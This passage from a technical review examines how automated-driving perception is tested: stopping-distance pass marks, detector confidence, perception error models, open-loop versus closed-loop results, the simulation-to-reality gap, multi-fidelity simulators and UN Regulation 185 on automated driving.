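braking distance = *s*² ÷ (250 × *f*)

stopping distance = reaction distance + braking distance

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a one-second reaction time:

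- On dry asphalt, with a friction of 0.75, the car needs 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres.
- On wet asphalt, with a friction of 0.25, it needs 13.4 + 37.3 = 50.7 metres.

Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as a comfortable stop, but a friction coefficient of 0.75 means braking at about 7.4 m/s², which most passengers would consider an emergency stop. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car would need about 43 metres to stop.

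Five detectors examine each image, and any confidence below 0.20 counts as zero. The detectors pass if their mean confidence reaches 0.75 before the car comes within the stopping distance and stays at or above 0.75 afterwards. It must stay that high because a planner might release the brakes if the sign seemed to disappear.

The five detectors were two versions of YOLO and three of DETR. All five came pretrained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. In CARLA, a simulated car drove towards the sign at a constant 30 mph whatever the detectors reported, so the test was open-loop. The first set of 972 scenarios covered every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 scenarios had more extreme weather and more ways of hiding or altering the sign, including trees, graffiti and adversarial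 patches.

Many scenarios passed. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun did the most harm, and obstructions delayed recognition further. Vassilev and colleagues present the failures as individual cases, without an overall pass rate:

| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | About 13.5 m |
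| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Clear, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the ambulance case, the car would be almost level with the sign before it began to brake, because at 30 mph it travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time. In the tree case, the mean confidence rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres but then dropped again, so the second condition would have failed even if the first had been met in time.

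The researchers also made two runs with a real, human-driven car towards a stop sign partly hidden by someone standing in front of it. At 10 mph, the mean confidence passed 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign. At about 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of roughly 6 metres. This drop made the run a failure, although a test that checked confidence only at the stopping distance would have passed it. At 25 mph, the confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of just under 20 metres and did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres. The results confirm that late recognition and sudden losses of confidence also happen with a real camera, but two runs are too few to show how often.

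### Weaknesses of the pass mark

All the simulated scenarios used the same stopping distance, 25.55 metres, even in rain. Vassilev and colleagues fixed it so that they could compare how different conditions affect perception, so a pass in the rain does not show that the car could have stopped. Detectors that recognised the sign at 30 metres and stayed confident from then on would pass, but on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the car would still be travelling at about 36 km/h when it reached the sign. The study gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy roads, and even at 0.6 the stopping distance is 29 metres.

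A confidence of 0.75 can be read as a 75 percent probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 75 percent of its detections with that confidence are correct. Detectors are often overconfident or underconfident, and by different amounts, so the same confidence from two detectors can mean different things. A tester can check calibration on labelled images, but would have to repeat the check in fog and darkness, where calibration may change.

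Averaging the detectors' confidence scores can also hide a failure. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.94 and the fifth misses the sign completely, the mean is 0.75 and the test passes. A car that used only the fifth detector would fail to recognise the sign. The mean is useful for finding conditions that are hard for detectors in general, but a test of a particular car needs the output of that car's own software.

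The detectors can agree and still be wrong. In the real run at 25 mph, all five failed to detect the stop sign at the stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues treat close agreement on a low confidence as a systemic failure. Because all five detectors were trained on the same photographs, they may share weaknesses.

Finally, every scenario contained a stop sign. A detector that reported a stop sign in every image would have passed them all, but it would make a car brake at random in traffic. The test also needs matching scenarios without a sign, in which the detectors must stay below the limit.

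### How a missed detection reaches the planner

In most driving systems, a tracker between the detector and the planner links detections of the same object from frame to frame. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) used a simple tracker. It predicts each vehicle's next position by assuming constant speed and direction, then looks for a detection within 2 metres of it. If there is none, the tracker continues with its prediction. After one second without a detection, it deletes the object.

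Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, the detector misses a stopped car in 15 frames out of 100, and the tracker keeps an object for about one second after its last detection. Recall is 0.85 however the misses are distributed. If they are scattered, the tracker fills every gap and the planner's input always includes the stopped car. If all 15 come in a row, the stopped car is missing from the planner's input for about half a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres.

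Filling a gap in detections with a prediction is safe only if the prediction is right. If a pedestrian stops or turns during the gap, the tracker will keep moving her estimated position along her old path. A tracker also needs a rule for accepting new objects. The tracker Sadeghi and colleagues used accepts an object after a single detection, so a phantom that lasts one frame reaches the planner. Requiring three detections would remove it, but at ten frames a second this would delay the response to every real object by 0.2 seconds.

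### Perception error models

To find out what such errors do to the driving, testers can leave out the images and give a planner a realistically flawed list of objects. A perception error model produces this list. It takes the true objects from the simulator and adds the kinds of mistakes that a real perception system makes. Piazzoni and colleagues built and used their models as follows:

1. They ran recordings from nuScenes through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared the output with the labels.
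2. They sorted the results by the object's direction, its distance and how much of it was visible.
3. For each group, they estimated how likely a detected object was to remain detected in the next frame, and an undetected one to remain undetected. They also measured the errors in distance and direction.
4. In a simulator, they applied these probabilities and errors to the true objects and passed the result to Apollo's planner.

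The probabilities in the third step determine how long the gaps last. If an undetected object has a probability *q* of remaining undetected in the next frame, the average gap is 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) frames. This is 1.1 frames when *q* is 0.1 and 10 frames when *q* is 0.9. Two systems that each detect an object in 90 percent of frames can have average gaps this different.

Piazzoni and colleagues built one model for a camera alone, one for lidar alone and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each model in 500 simulations in which a pedestrian walked out in front of the car. The car came within a metre of her in 99.2 percent of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model detected her about as often as the others, so comparing detection rates would not have shown this difference. Its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision.

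The result applies only to one version of Apollo's camera software. The models cannot produce phantom objects because they only alter objects that exist. They also do not include weather. To use this method for fog, a tester would first have to run the perception software on foggy data and fit a separate model at each severity level.

### Injecting chosen errors

Nascimento and colleagues, whose intersection tests appeared earlier, chose the errors themselves, which let them include phantoms. They call the errors hallucinations. Without any injected errors, a little over 1 percent of the runs ended in a collision. The table shows how each type of error changed the odds:

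| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | 4.92 times |
| Angular shift | 2.52 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 times |
| Delay | 1.81 times |
| Proportional error in distance | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

These averages hide large differences. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on its own. Shifting the vehicles 25 degrees to the right raised the odds more than sevenfold, but shifts to the left did not significantly change them. When the missed or phantom vehicle was third in the line of crossing traffic, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal. The same error can therefore be dangerous, harmless or helpful depending on where the other vehicles are, so a ranking from one intersection should not be treated as a general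 list of the worst errors.

Errors that came and went multiplied the odds by 2.34, and permanent ones by 3.86. The figure for permanent errors probably understates their danger. The program made one random draw at the start of each run to determine whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1 and 50 percent. Averaged over the settings, more than four-fifths of the runs in this group would have contained no error.

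This also casts doubt on the study's other measure, the smallest gap between the cars. The average gap was 8.62 metres without injected errors and 1.73 metres less in the runs assigned to permanent errors. If only about 18 percent of those runs contained an error, the average could have fallen by at most about 1.6 metres, even if every run with an error had ended in contact, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the probability of an error, from no significant change at 1 and 5 percent to 8.5 times at 50 percent.

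### Crashes despite high perception scores

Sadeghi and colleagues searched for the smallest perception errors that would still lead a planner into a collision. Starting with a simulated drive that ended safely, they hid one vehicle at a time to find out which ones the planner needed to know about. For each of these, they used a binary search to find the shortest disappearance that still caused a collision. They then restored some of the missing detections, added small errors in position and direction, and kept any change that raised the perception score without preventing the collision.

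In a left turn across traffic, the car crashed even though the final version had one missed detection and 389 correct ones, with an average position error of 6 centimetres. That version scored 0.98 out of 1 on the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and direction. Most of the errors found scored higher than 99 percent of the results that a leading detector achieved on real recordings. Following another car was harder to disrupt, and crashes there required at least 63 missed detections.

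These crashes show that no pass mark on such a score can guarantee safe driving, but such crashes may be very rare. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collisions in any scenario. Small random changes to the errors also prevented many of the crashes, so the timing and combination of errors had to be quite exact. The researchers could not calculate the total probability of such combinations, so they could not show that it was low enough to ignore.

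### Disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests

In a closed loop, small steering errors can build up until the car leaves its lane, which cannot happen on a recorded route. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise a safe alternative, such as giving a cyclist more room than the original driver did.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) testing for automated driving. Open-loop tests missed many of the safety violations that closed-loop tests found, but large open-loop errors always led to severe violations in the closed loop. On this evidence, a tester could use open-loop tests to reject software but not to approve it.

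Tests on a real car weaken even that rule. Lambertenghi and colleagues, whose Volkswagen Passat left its lane under corruptions that had looked mild on recordings, also found that some corruptions badly affected the model's output but had little visible effect on the driving. Lidar corruptions consistently made the software lose objects, but the size of that loss was a weak guide to whether the car would fail. The car drove along a single street with no intersections, where many lost objects may not have mattered.

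The choice of score can also change which inputs look dangerous. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested a driving model on 688 scenes, each with a known hazard, and measured both collisions and the average distance between the planned path and the reference path:

| Condition | Collisions | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 16.1% | 1.10 |
| Glare covering the hazard | 19.9% | 1.15 |
| The same glare elsewhere in the image | 15.7% | 1.12 |
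| Rain | 16.6% | 1.20 |
| Fog | 20.2% | 1.21 |

Rain increased path error about as much as fog did, and more than glare, but it had little effect on collisions. Fog and glare over the hazard both increased collisions. The position of the glare mattered more than its presence, so a test that adds glare at random positions will often underestimate its effect.

The same problem affects comparisons between driving systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between path error and closed-loop driving scores. UniAD had one of the lowest path errors (0.73) but the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had a higher error (0.92) and the best driving score. NAVSIM's open-loop score, which accounts for safety, predicted the driving scores much better but still ranked some systems differently.

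A crash in closed-loop simulation is not always a perception failure. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), braking could not have prevented most collisions on the simulated routes. The study excludes side and rear impacts, as well as collisions where the need to brake arose too late, which at 30 mph means less than about 2.6 seconds before contact. Depending on the perception software, 2 to 8 preventable collisions remained in 465 runs, too few to rank the software reliably. The study therefore also counts how often the car failed to brake when it needed to and how often it braked hard for no reason.

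Repeating only the open-loop failures in the closed loop saves time, but it would miss the kind of failure that Ul Haq and colleagues found only in the closed loop. Testers should also run a random sample of the cases that passed the open-loop test. The share of these that fails in the closed loop gives an estimate of how many failures the open-loop test misses.

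## How well do simulated results predict real ones?

A simulated test can be wrong in two ways. It can pass software that would fail on the road, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call false confidence. It can also fail software that would work on the road, which they call a false alarm. Both result from the reality gap, the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. A false alarm wastes engineers' time because they look for a fault that exists only in the simulator. False confidence is worse because a dangerous fault stays in the product and nobody looks for it.

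To measure both, testers have to run the same scenarios in simulation and physically. Suppose they run 200 scenarios both ways:

| | Fails physically | Passes physically |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 12 | 18 (false alarms) |
| **Passes in simulation** | 8 (false confidence) | 162 |

share of physical failures that simulation caught = 12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 60%

share of simulated failures that were real = 12 ÷ (12 + 18) = 40%

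When failures are rare, overall agreement mostly reflects the number of easy scenarios in the test. The simulated and real verdicts agree in 174 of the 200 scenarios, or 87 percent, but a simulator that passed every scenario would agree in 180, or 90 percent, and catch no failures.

Testers often repeat only the simulated failures on the track. This tells them how many were false alarms, but as with open-loop tests, they also have to repeat some of the simulated passes to find failures the simulation missed.

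### Comparing images, detections, driving and verdicts

Physical driving tests are expensive, so researchers often compare something that is easier to measure:

| What testers compare | Example | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Brightness, colour, noise, lidar distances | A small but important object that looks wrong |
| Perception output | Which objects the model detects, and where | Errors that grow once the car reacts to them |
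| Vehicle behaviour | Path, speed, braking | Whether a small difference causes a collision |
| Verdicts | Pass or fail | A matching verdict that has a different cause |

Two images can look almost identical and still give different detections. Suppose an image has 1920 × 1080 pixels, and a distant pedestrian covers 1,000 of them. The simulator draws her 60 brightness levels (out of 255) too close to the background, so she almost disappears. A common measure, the mean squared error, averages the squared difference over all the pixels:

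- For the faded pedestrian, it is 1,000 × 60² ÷ 2,073,600, or about 1.7.
- For an image that is 5 levels too bright everywhere, it is 5², or 25.

By this measure, the brighter image is about 14 times worse than the one with the faded pedestrian. However, a detector would probably handle the brighter image normally, and it could easily miss the faded pedestrian.

Synthetic and real images that look similar to a person can still produce different internal representations in a neural network, and therefore different responses.

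Similarity scores for individual parts of a scene have the same weakness. *DriveE2E* (2025), a collection of driving scenarios rebuilt from real intersections, reports a similarity of 91 percent for lanes, 92 percent for vehicles and 50 percent for surrounding buildings. These figures do not measure whether a detector would find the same vehicles in the real and simulated scenes. The low score for buildings may not matter unless their shadows or reflections affect what the camera sees.

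Comparing detections is more direct, but totals can be misleading. If a model finds 80 of 100 pedestrians in real images and 80 of the same 100 in simulated ones, its recall is 0.8 both times. But it may have missed the same 20 people both times, or two entirely different groups of 20. If the groups are entirely different, the real and simulated results disagree about 40 people, so testers should compare the results object by object.

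Almost identical driving can also lead to opposite verdicts, as when one car stops 10 centimetres short of a pedestrian and another touches her.

The comparison a tester needs depends on the claim. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that participating practitioners judged a simulator's fidelity by its intended use. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

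### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped the research by selecting, from 4,195 publications, 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 76 percent try to reduce the gap, and 94 percent report some form of validation or measurement. They sort the main metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies report metrics from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

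Perception is among the most popular subjects, with 105 of the 235 studies. Of these, 56 concern cameras alone, 23 lidar alone and 10 radar alone, while the rest combine sensors. The most common sensor and perception metrics are detection accuracy (30 studies) and average precision (27), and many studies score how closely simulated images match real ones. Only eight of the 235 studies report pass-or-fail or disengagement rates (how often automated driving had to stop or hand over control), and 26 report collision rates, with some overlap between the two groups. But a rate alone does not show whether the same scenarios failed in simulation and in reality.

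The mapping also sets out what this evidence fails to establish:

- Beating an older simulator does not show that the remaining gap is small enough. Fifteen of the studies that only try to reduce the gap contain no substantive evaluation at all.
- A recorded dataset can support a claim about images or detections, but not about closed-loop driving.
- A study may measure both image quality and driving without showing that one affected the other. To link an unrealistic image to a wrong verdict, researchers have to show that it changed the driving, and that this change was large enough to alter the verdict.

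Lambertenghi's team did not record enough detail to count how many studies establish that link. They also searched only one database, for peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, so they missed manufacturers' unpublished comparisons.

They recommend building shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs, with counts for all four combinations of simulated and physical pass or fail, and separate results for cases close to the pass mark. Running the simulation more times can't replace these comparisons. If a simulated lens is too clean, 1,000 runs will give a more precise result than ten but won't remove the error the lens introduces.

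Paired runs can also correct for a simulator's bias. Suppose cars stop an average of 3.0 metres from a pedestrian in 10,000 simulated runs. When 20 of those scenarios are repeated on a track, the real cars stop an average of 0.4 metres closer than they did in the same scenarios in simulation, so a better estimate of the real average is 2.6 metres. The mapping describes a method called Sim2Val that uses paired measurements in a similar way. The quality of the correction depends on which scenarios are paired, and 20 runs in clear weather would be little help in correcting results for fog.

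### Checks of simulated cameras

Engineers can check a camera model without driving anywhere. In *Validating NVIDIA DRIVE Sim Camera Models*, NVIDIA describes photographing calibration charts in a laboratory with 12 vehicle cameras, then rebuilding the laboratory in its simulator. Engineers ran the same calibration software on the real and simulated images and compared the results:

- The camera positions agreed to within 3 centimetres and their orientations to within 0.4 degrees.
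- The largest difference in lens distortion was 0.58 percent of the field of view, for the front fisheye camera.
- The corners of the charts were an average of 1.4 pixels apart in the two sets of images, or 1.62 pixels when the simulator ran in real time. For real cameras, NVIDIA accepts up to 2 pixels.

These errors are small but not always negligible. At 50 metres, an error of 0.4 degrees makes an object appear about 35 centimetres to one side of its true position. NVIDIA points out that no standard defined an acceptable error for a sensor model, so it used the error of real calibrations as its limit.

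The engineers then photographed a colour chart and found that the simulated colours were close to the real ones. But their measure of colour difference is based on human vision, and NVIDIA had not yet tested how such differences affect a neural network. The chart was also well lit, so the test doesn't show how accurately the simulator reproduces headlight glare or noise at night.

Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues describe a similar approach from PRISSMA, a French research project, in *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*. They built a digital copy of an optical test bench and used it to compare three real cameras with simulated versions. The comparison covered lens distortion and vignetting, the darkening of an image towards its corners. Their equipment also included a backlit chart for measuring noise.

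Such checks are good at finding faults in a camera model, such as an incorrectly simulated lens, without a driving test. But if a model passes all of them, the software can still behave differently in simulated scenes than in real ones.

### Paired tests with a small car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports matching tests with a small indoor car and its digital copy. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. It used either a neural network that steered from camera images or a modular system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor.

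They tested each system in four ways: in reality, in pure simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where the program added virtual objects to the real sensor data. The table shows the share of runs that failed:

| System and track | Reality | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
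| Camera, hard obstacles | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 3/3 |
| Lidar, easy obstacles | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Lidar, hard obstacles | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 0/3 |

The real car failed in 7 of its 29 runs, and the purely simulated one in 5 of 29. These totals are fairly close, but pairing the runs gives a very different picture:

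| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 0 | 5 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 7 | 17 |

Pure simulation caught none of the seven real failures, and all five of the failures it produced were false alarms.

The false alarms came from the camera network, which the researchers had trained on real images. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulated images scored only 0.21 in scenes with obstacles. The simulated car also turned left too sharply, with a radius about 45 percent smaller than the real car's. Using the real car with simulated images corrected the steering, but the network still failed all five runs, so the images were the more likely cause. With mixed-reality images, which scored 0.93, the failures disappeared.

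In the unfamiliar room, the same network failed in reality but passed in simulation. The researchers suspect that the simulated room lacked the visual changes that made the network fail in the real one. Unrealistic images can therefore cause false alarms in one place and missed failures in another, so a tester cannot assume that a crude simulator's errors will all be false alarms.

They can also make no difference. On the track with easy obstacles, the network completed every run in every version, even though the simulated images came from the same simulator.

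The lidar system's real failures came instead from its detector, which found some obstacles late. The simulated sensor gave the detector cleaner data. When the researchers bypassed the detector and gave the planner the true obstacle positions, the car completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The average difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The simulator was therefore adequate for testing this planner but misleading for testing the lidar system's perception, a distinction the practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* also made.

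With simulated sensor data, the real car failed two of the eight runs with the lidar system, half as many as in the real tests. But it hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place, so comparing only the number of failures would overstate how well this set-up reproduced the real ones. Mixed reality matched the real results much better. Both the mixed-reality and real tests had two collisions and two lane departures, and the collisions happened at the same obstacle.

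These results come from one small car on simple indoor tracks, and the simulator was not photorealistic. The researchers say this may have exaggerated the gap, though they expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators. Mixed reality also needs a physical car and a place to drive it, so it cannot replace the thousands of cheap runs that testers want from a simulator.

### Neural simulators on a full-size car

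The Munich street that Jannussi and colleagues rebuilt allows a similar comparison for a full-size car. With CARLA's ordinary images, the simulated car left the road twice and crashed once. These three failures were false alarms, because the real car had completed the route every time, and they did not occur with images from the neural reconstruction.

The reconstructed images were much closer to the recording, though far from identical. Their average signal-to-noise score rose from 11.2 to 16.7 decibels, which means the typical pixel error fell from roughly 70 brightness levels to 37, out of 255. An error of 37 levels would be easy to see, yet the network could still drive. A separate measure of how much the images as a group differ from real ones fell from 245.9 to 37.7.

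The driving differed more between simulation and reality than the verdicts did. The simulated car spent most of its time outside the expected corridor, and its steering was about a quarter less jerky than the real car's. Leaving the corridor caused no collision on a street without moving traffic, but it might have caused one with an oncoming car.

Because the real car never failed, the experiment could reveal failures that occur only in simulation, but not real failures that the simulation misses. A neural simulator that removed every difficulty from the street would have produced the same three passes. Researchers would have to reconstruct scenes in which the real software fails to find out whether these simulators can reproduce a failure. Three runs are also a small sample, since a car that failed half the time would still complete all three one time in eight.

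There is still little evidence on neural reconstruction. In the mapping, only six of the 179 studies that try to reduce the gap use it, compared with 14 that generate content with diffusion models. Reconstructions get worse away from the recorded path, so testers need to check new viewpoints separately.

### Simulated failures repeated on a real vehicle

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines camera and lidar data. The researchers searched for sensor faults that caused safety violations in simulation, then recreated some of them on a real vehicle. For each fault, they chose ten simulated failures and repeated the selection five times.

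| Fault | How they recreated it | Simulated failures that recurred, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Partly covered lens | Paper over part of the lens | 60% |
| Debris on the lens | Coloured confetti | 62% |
| Lidar moved from its position | A different mounting position | 80% |
| Lidar turned from its direction | A different mounting angle | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | A powerful flashlight | 92% |

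The researchers conclude that the faults have reliable effects that match the simulation. That seems too strong for the camera faults, since about four in ten of the simulated failures did not recur in the physical tests. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may have disappeared because confetti and paper did not quite match the simulated fault. For safety, the researchers replaced other road users with cardboard boxes, so the tests do not show whether the vehicle would have recognised a person.

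The researchers retested only failures found in simulation, and only for faults that caused many failures. Mist on the lens caused an average of just 0.2 safety violations per simulated run, so they did not recreate it. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether real mist is more harmful than simulated mist.

Tests of ordinary driver assistance can cover passes as well as failures. In *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026) compared standard regulatory tests on a proving ground with the same tests in a calibrated simulator. They measured braking response time, the distance between vehicles, sideways deviation, when the system activated and how accurately it tracked its target. They judged the virtual and physical results highly interchangeable in several scenarios and proposed correlation thresholds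 for deciding which tests could become virtual.

Thresholds for agreement between simulated and real results need to limit the size of the error as well as require a high correlation. If the simulated car always brakes half a second earlier than the real one, the two sets of braking times can correlate perfectly while the simulated car passes tests that the real one fails. Close agreement in a standard test is evidence only for the conditions of that test, so testers would need new comparisons before adding fog or glare.

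### Agreement between simulators

When physical tests are unavailable, testers can run a scenario in several simulators and keep only the failures that occur in all of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search that does this for two lane-keeping systems. Nearly 100 percent of the failures it found were "valid", which here means they did not depend on a particular simulator.

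Keeping only the failures that occur in more than one simulator is a sensible way to remove faults specific to one simulator, but it does not prove that the remaining failures are real. Two simulators may both leave out dirt on the windscreen, or use the same simplified fog equation, and so produce the same wrong result. This method can also discard a real failure if only one simulator models the effect that causes it.

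### How SimFusion combines cheap and detailed simulators

In multi-fidelity testing, a fast simulator runs most scenarios, and testers reserve a slower, more detailed one for cases where the extra detail could change the verdict. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway.

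For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, which supplied lidar data and calculated the car's physical motion. The cheap one gave the software the true positions of obstacles and used a simple model of the car. For FrenetiX, the detailed simulator was BeamNG.tech and the cheap one was CommonRoad, which works in two dimensions. A cheap run was between 1.8 and 4 times faster than a detailed one. The method works as follows:

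1. Testers run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. They train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
3. An evolutionary search generates new scenarios. If the classifier gives a probability of agreement above 0.8, the cheap simulator runs the scenario. Otherwise, the detailed one does.
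4. The search uses the results from both simulators to generate harder scenarios.
5. Testers repeat any failure from the cheap simulator in the detailed one to confirm it.

The classifier does not have to predict how the car will drive, only whether the extra detail is likely to change the verdict. Sorokin and colleagues argue that this is much easier to learn. They ran each search six times with the same time limit:

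| Scenario | Confirmed failures, cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31 percent fewer detailed runs. It also found a wider variety of failures in all three scenarios.

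The classifier probably accounts for only part of the gains that the researchers attribute to it. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random for each scenario was just 17 percent for Autoware Mini and 22 percent for FrenetiX. This implies that random choice would have found about 36 failures in the highway scenario, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come simply from mixing the two simulators.

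The savings depend on how often the simulators agree. Suppose a detailed run takes 60 seconds and a cheap one 15. If the classifier sends 70 percent of scenarios to the cheap simulator, the average time is:

0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 28.5 seconds

This is less than half the time of a detailed run. If the simulators often disagree and the classifier can send only 20 percent of tests to the faster one, the average is 51 seconds, a saving of 15 percent. The training runs also take 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, so the classifier saves time overall only if testers use it for enough searches. In the scenario where a car cuts in, SimFusion took slightly longer per test than the detailed simulator alone, 29.7 seconds compared with 28.5, so the extra failures it found there did not come from running more tests.

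Even if the results usually agree, the disagreements have to be predictable. The classifier can learn to send them to the detailed simulator if, for example, they occur only in fast approaches with a late-crossing pedestrian. But if they are scattered among otherwise ordinary scenarios, it will either send almost everything there or let failures through.

The simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these agreements were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios. The paper's error rates do not quite match its description of them, but however they are interpreted, the less detailed simulators caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the more detailed ones found.

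SimFusion reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Sorokin's team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one, where 20 percent of the crossing-pedestrian scenarios and 16 percent of the highway scenarios failed. That is tolerable for developers who want to find as many faults as possible in a short time, but it would be a serious weakness if a manufacturer presented those passes as evidence of safety.

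This method needs particular care in perception tests. A low-fidelity simulator that gives the software the true position of every obstacle will produce the same result in clear air and thick fog. It may agree with a detailed simulator in light fog but miss nearly every failure as visibility drops. Testers would have to add the severity of the conditions to the classifier's inputs, or give the low-fidelity simulator a perception error model fitted to each severity level.

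The "confirmed" failures are also confirmed only in CARLA or BeamNG.tech, not on a road. In principle, testers could train the same kind of classifier to predict when a simulator's results will differ from a real car's. But Sorokin and colleagues used 592 scenarios to compare results from their simulators, and few manufacturers would want to repeat that many near-collisions on a track.

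## What do road vehicle rules accept from virtual tests?

Regulators accept virtual tests as part, but not all, of the evidence for approving a road vehicle. The manufacturer has to show that its virtual test environment is good enough for the claims it supports. The rules give few figures for how closely simulated and real results must agree, or for how dark or foggy a test should get. Usually the manufacturer proposes these figures and an assessor decides whether to accept them.

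### Legal status of the UN rules

In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, voted for two regulations on automated driving systems. These systems do all the driving within their operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty whose members, including the US, write its rules into their own law.

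Press reports called both regulations adopted but differed on when they would take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June and gives January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them to take effect in about a month. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July 2026 opened a six-month objection period for Regulation 185. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object by then, but it will not take effect for countries that object. It was therefore still a draft in early December 2026.

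GTR 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national rules after the vote, and must notify WP.29 if it decides it cannot. China is already writing mandatory standards that add more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). So a manufacturer may still need different evidence in different countries.

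The official guidance is also unfinished. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from the UN commission that hosts WP.29, pairs the regulation's text with explanations and examples, including some on the credibility of simulation. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for more than a month before guidance on how assessors should apply it is adopted.

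### The safety case and its tests

Regulation 185 requires a manufacturer to submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor its cars after they go on sale. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer is therefore unlikely to face a standard fog test with a fixed pass mark.

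The safety case has to rest on virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the clauses on how much these tests must cover. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. According to the clauses it quotes, the manufacturer has to:

- describe how it finds and generates scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures
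- explain how its choice of scenarios gives "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain and its boundaries
- state the metrics and targets it used to decide what was reasonable

The assessor then checks whether the virtual, track and road results together cover enough to support the safety case.

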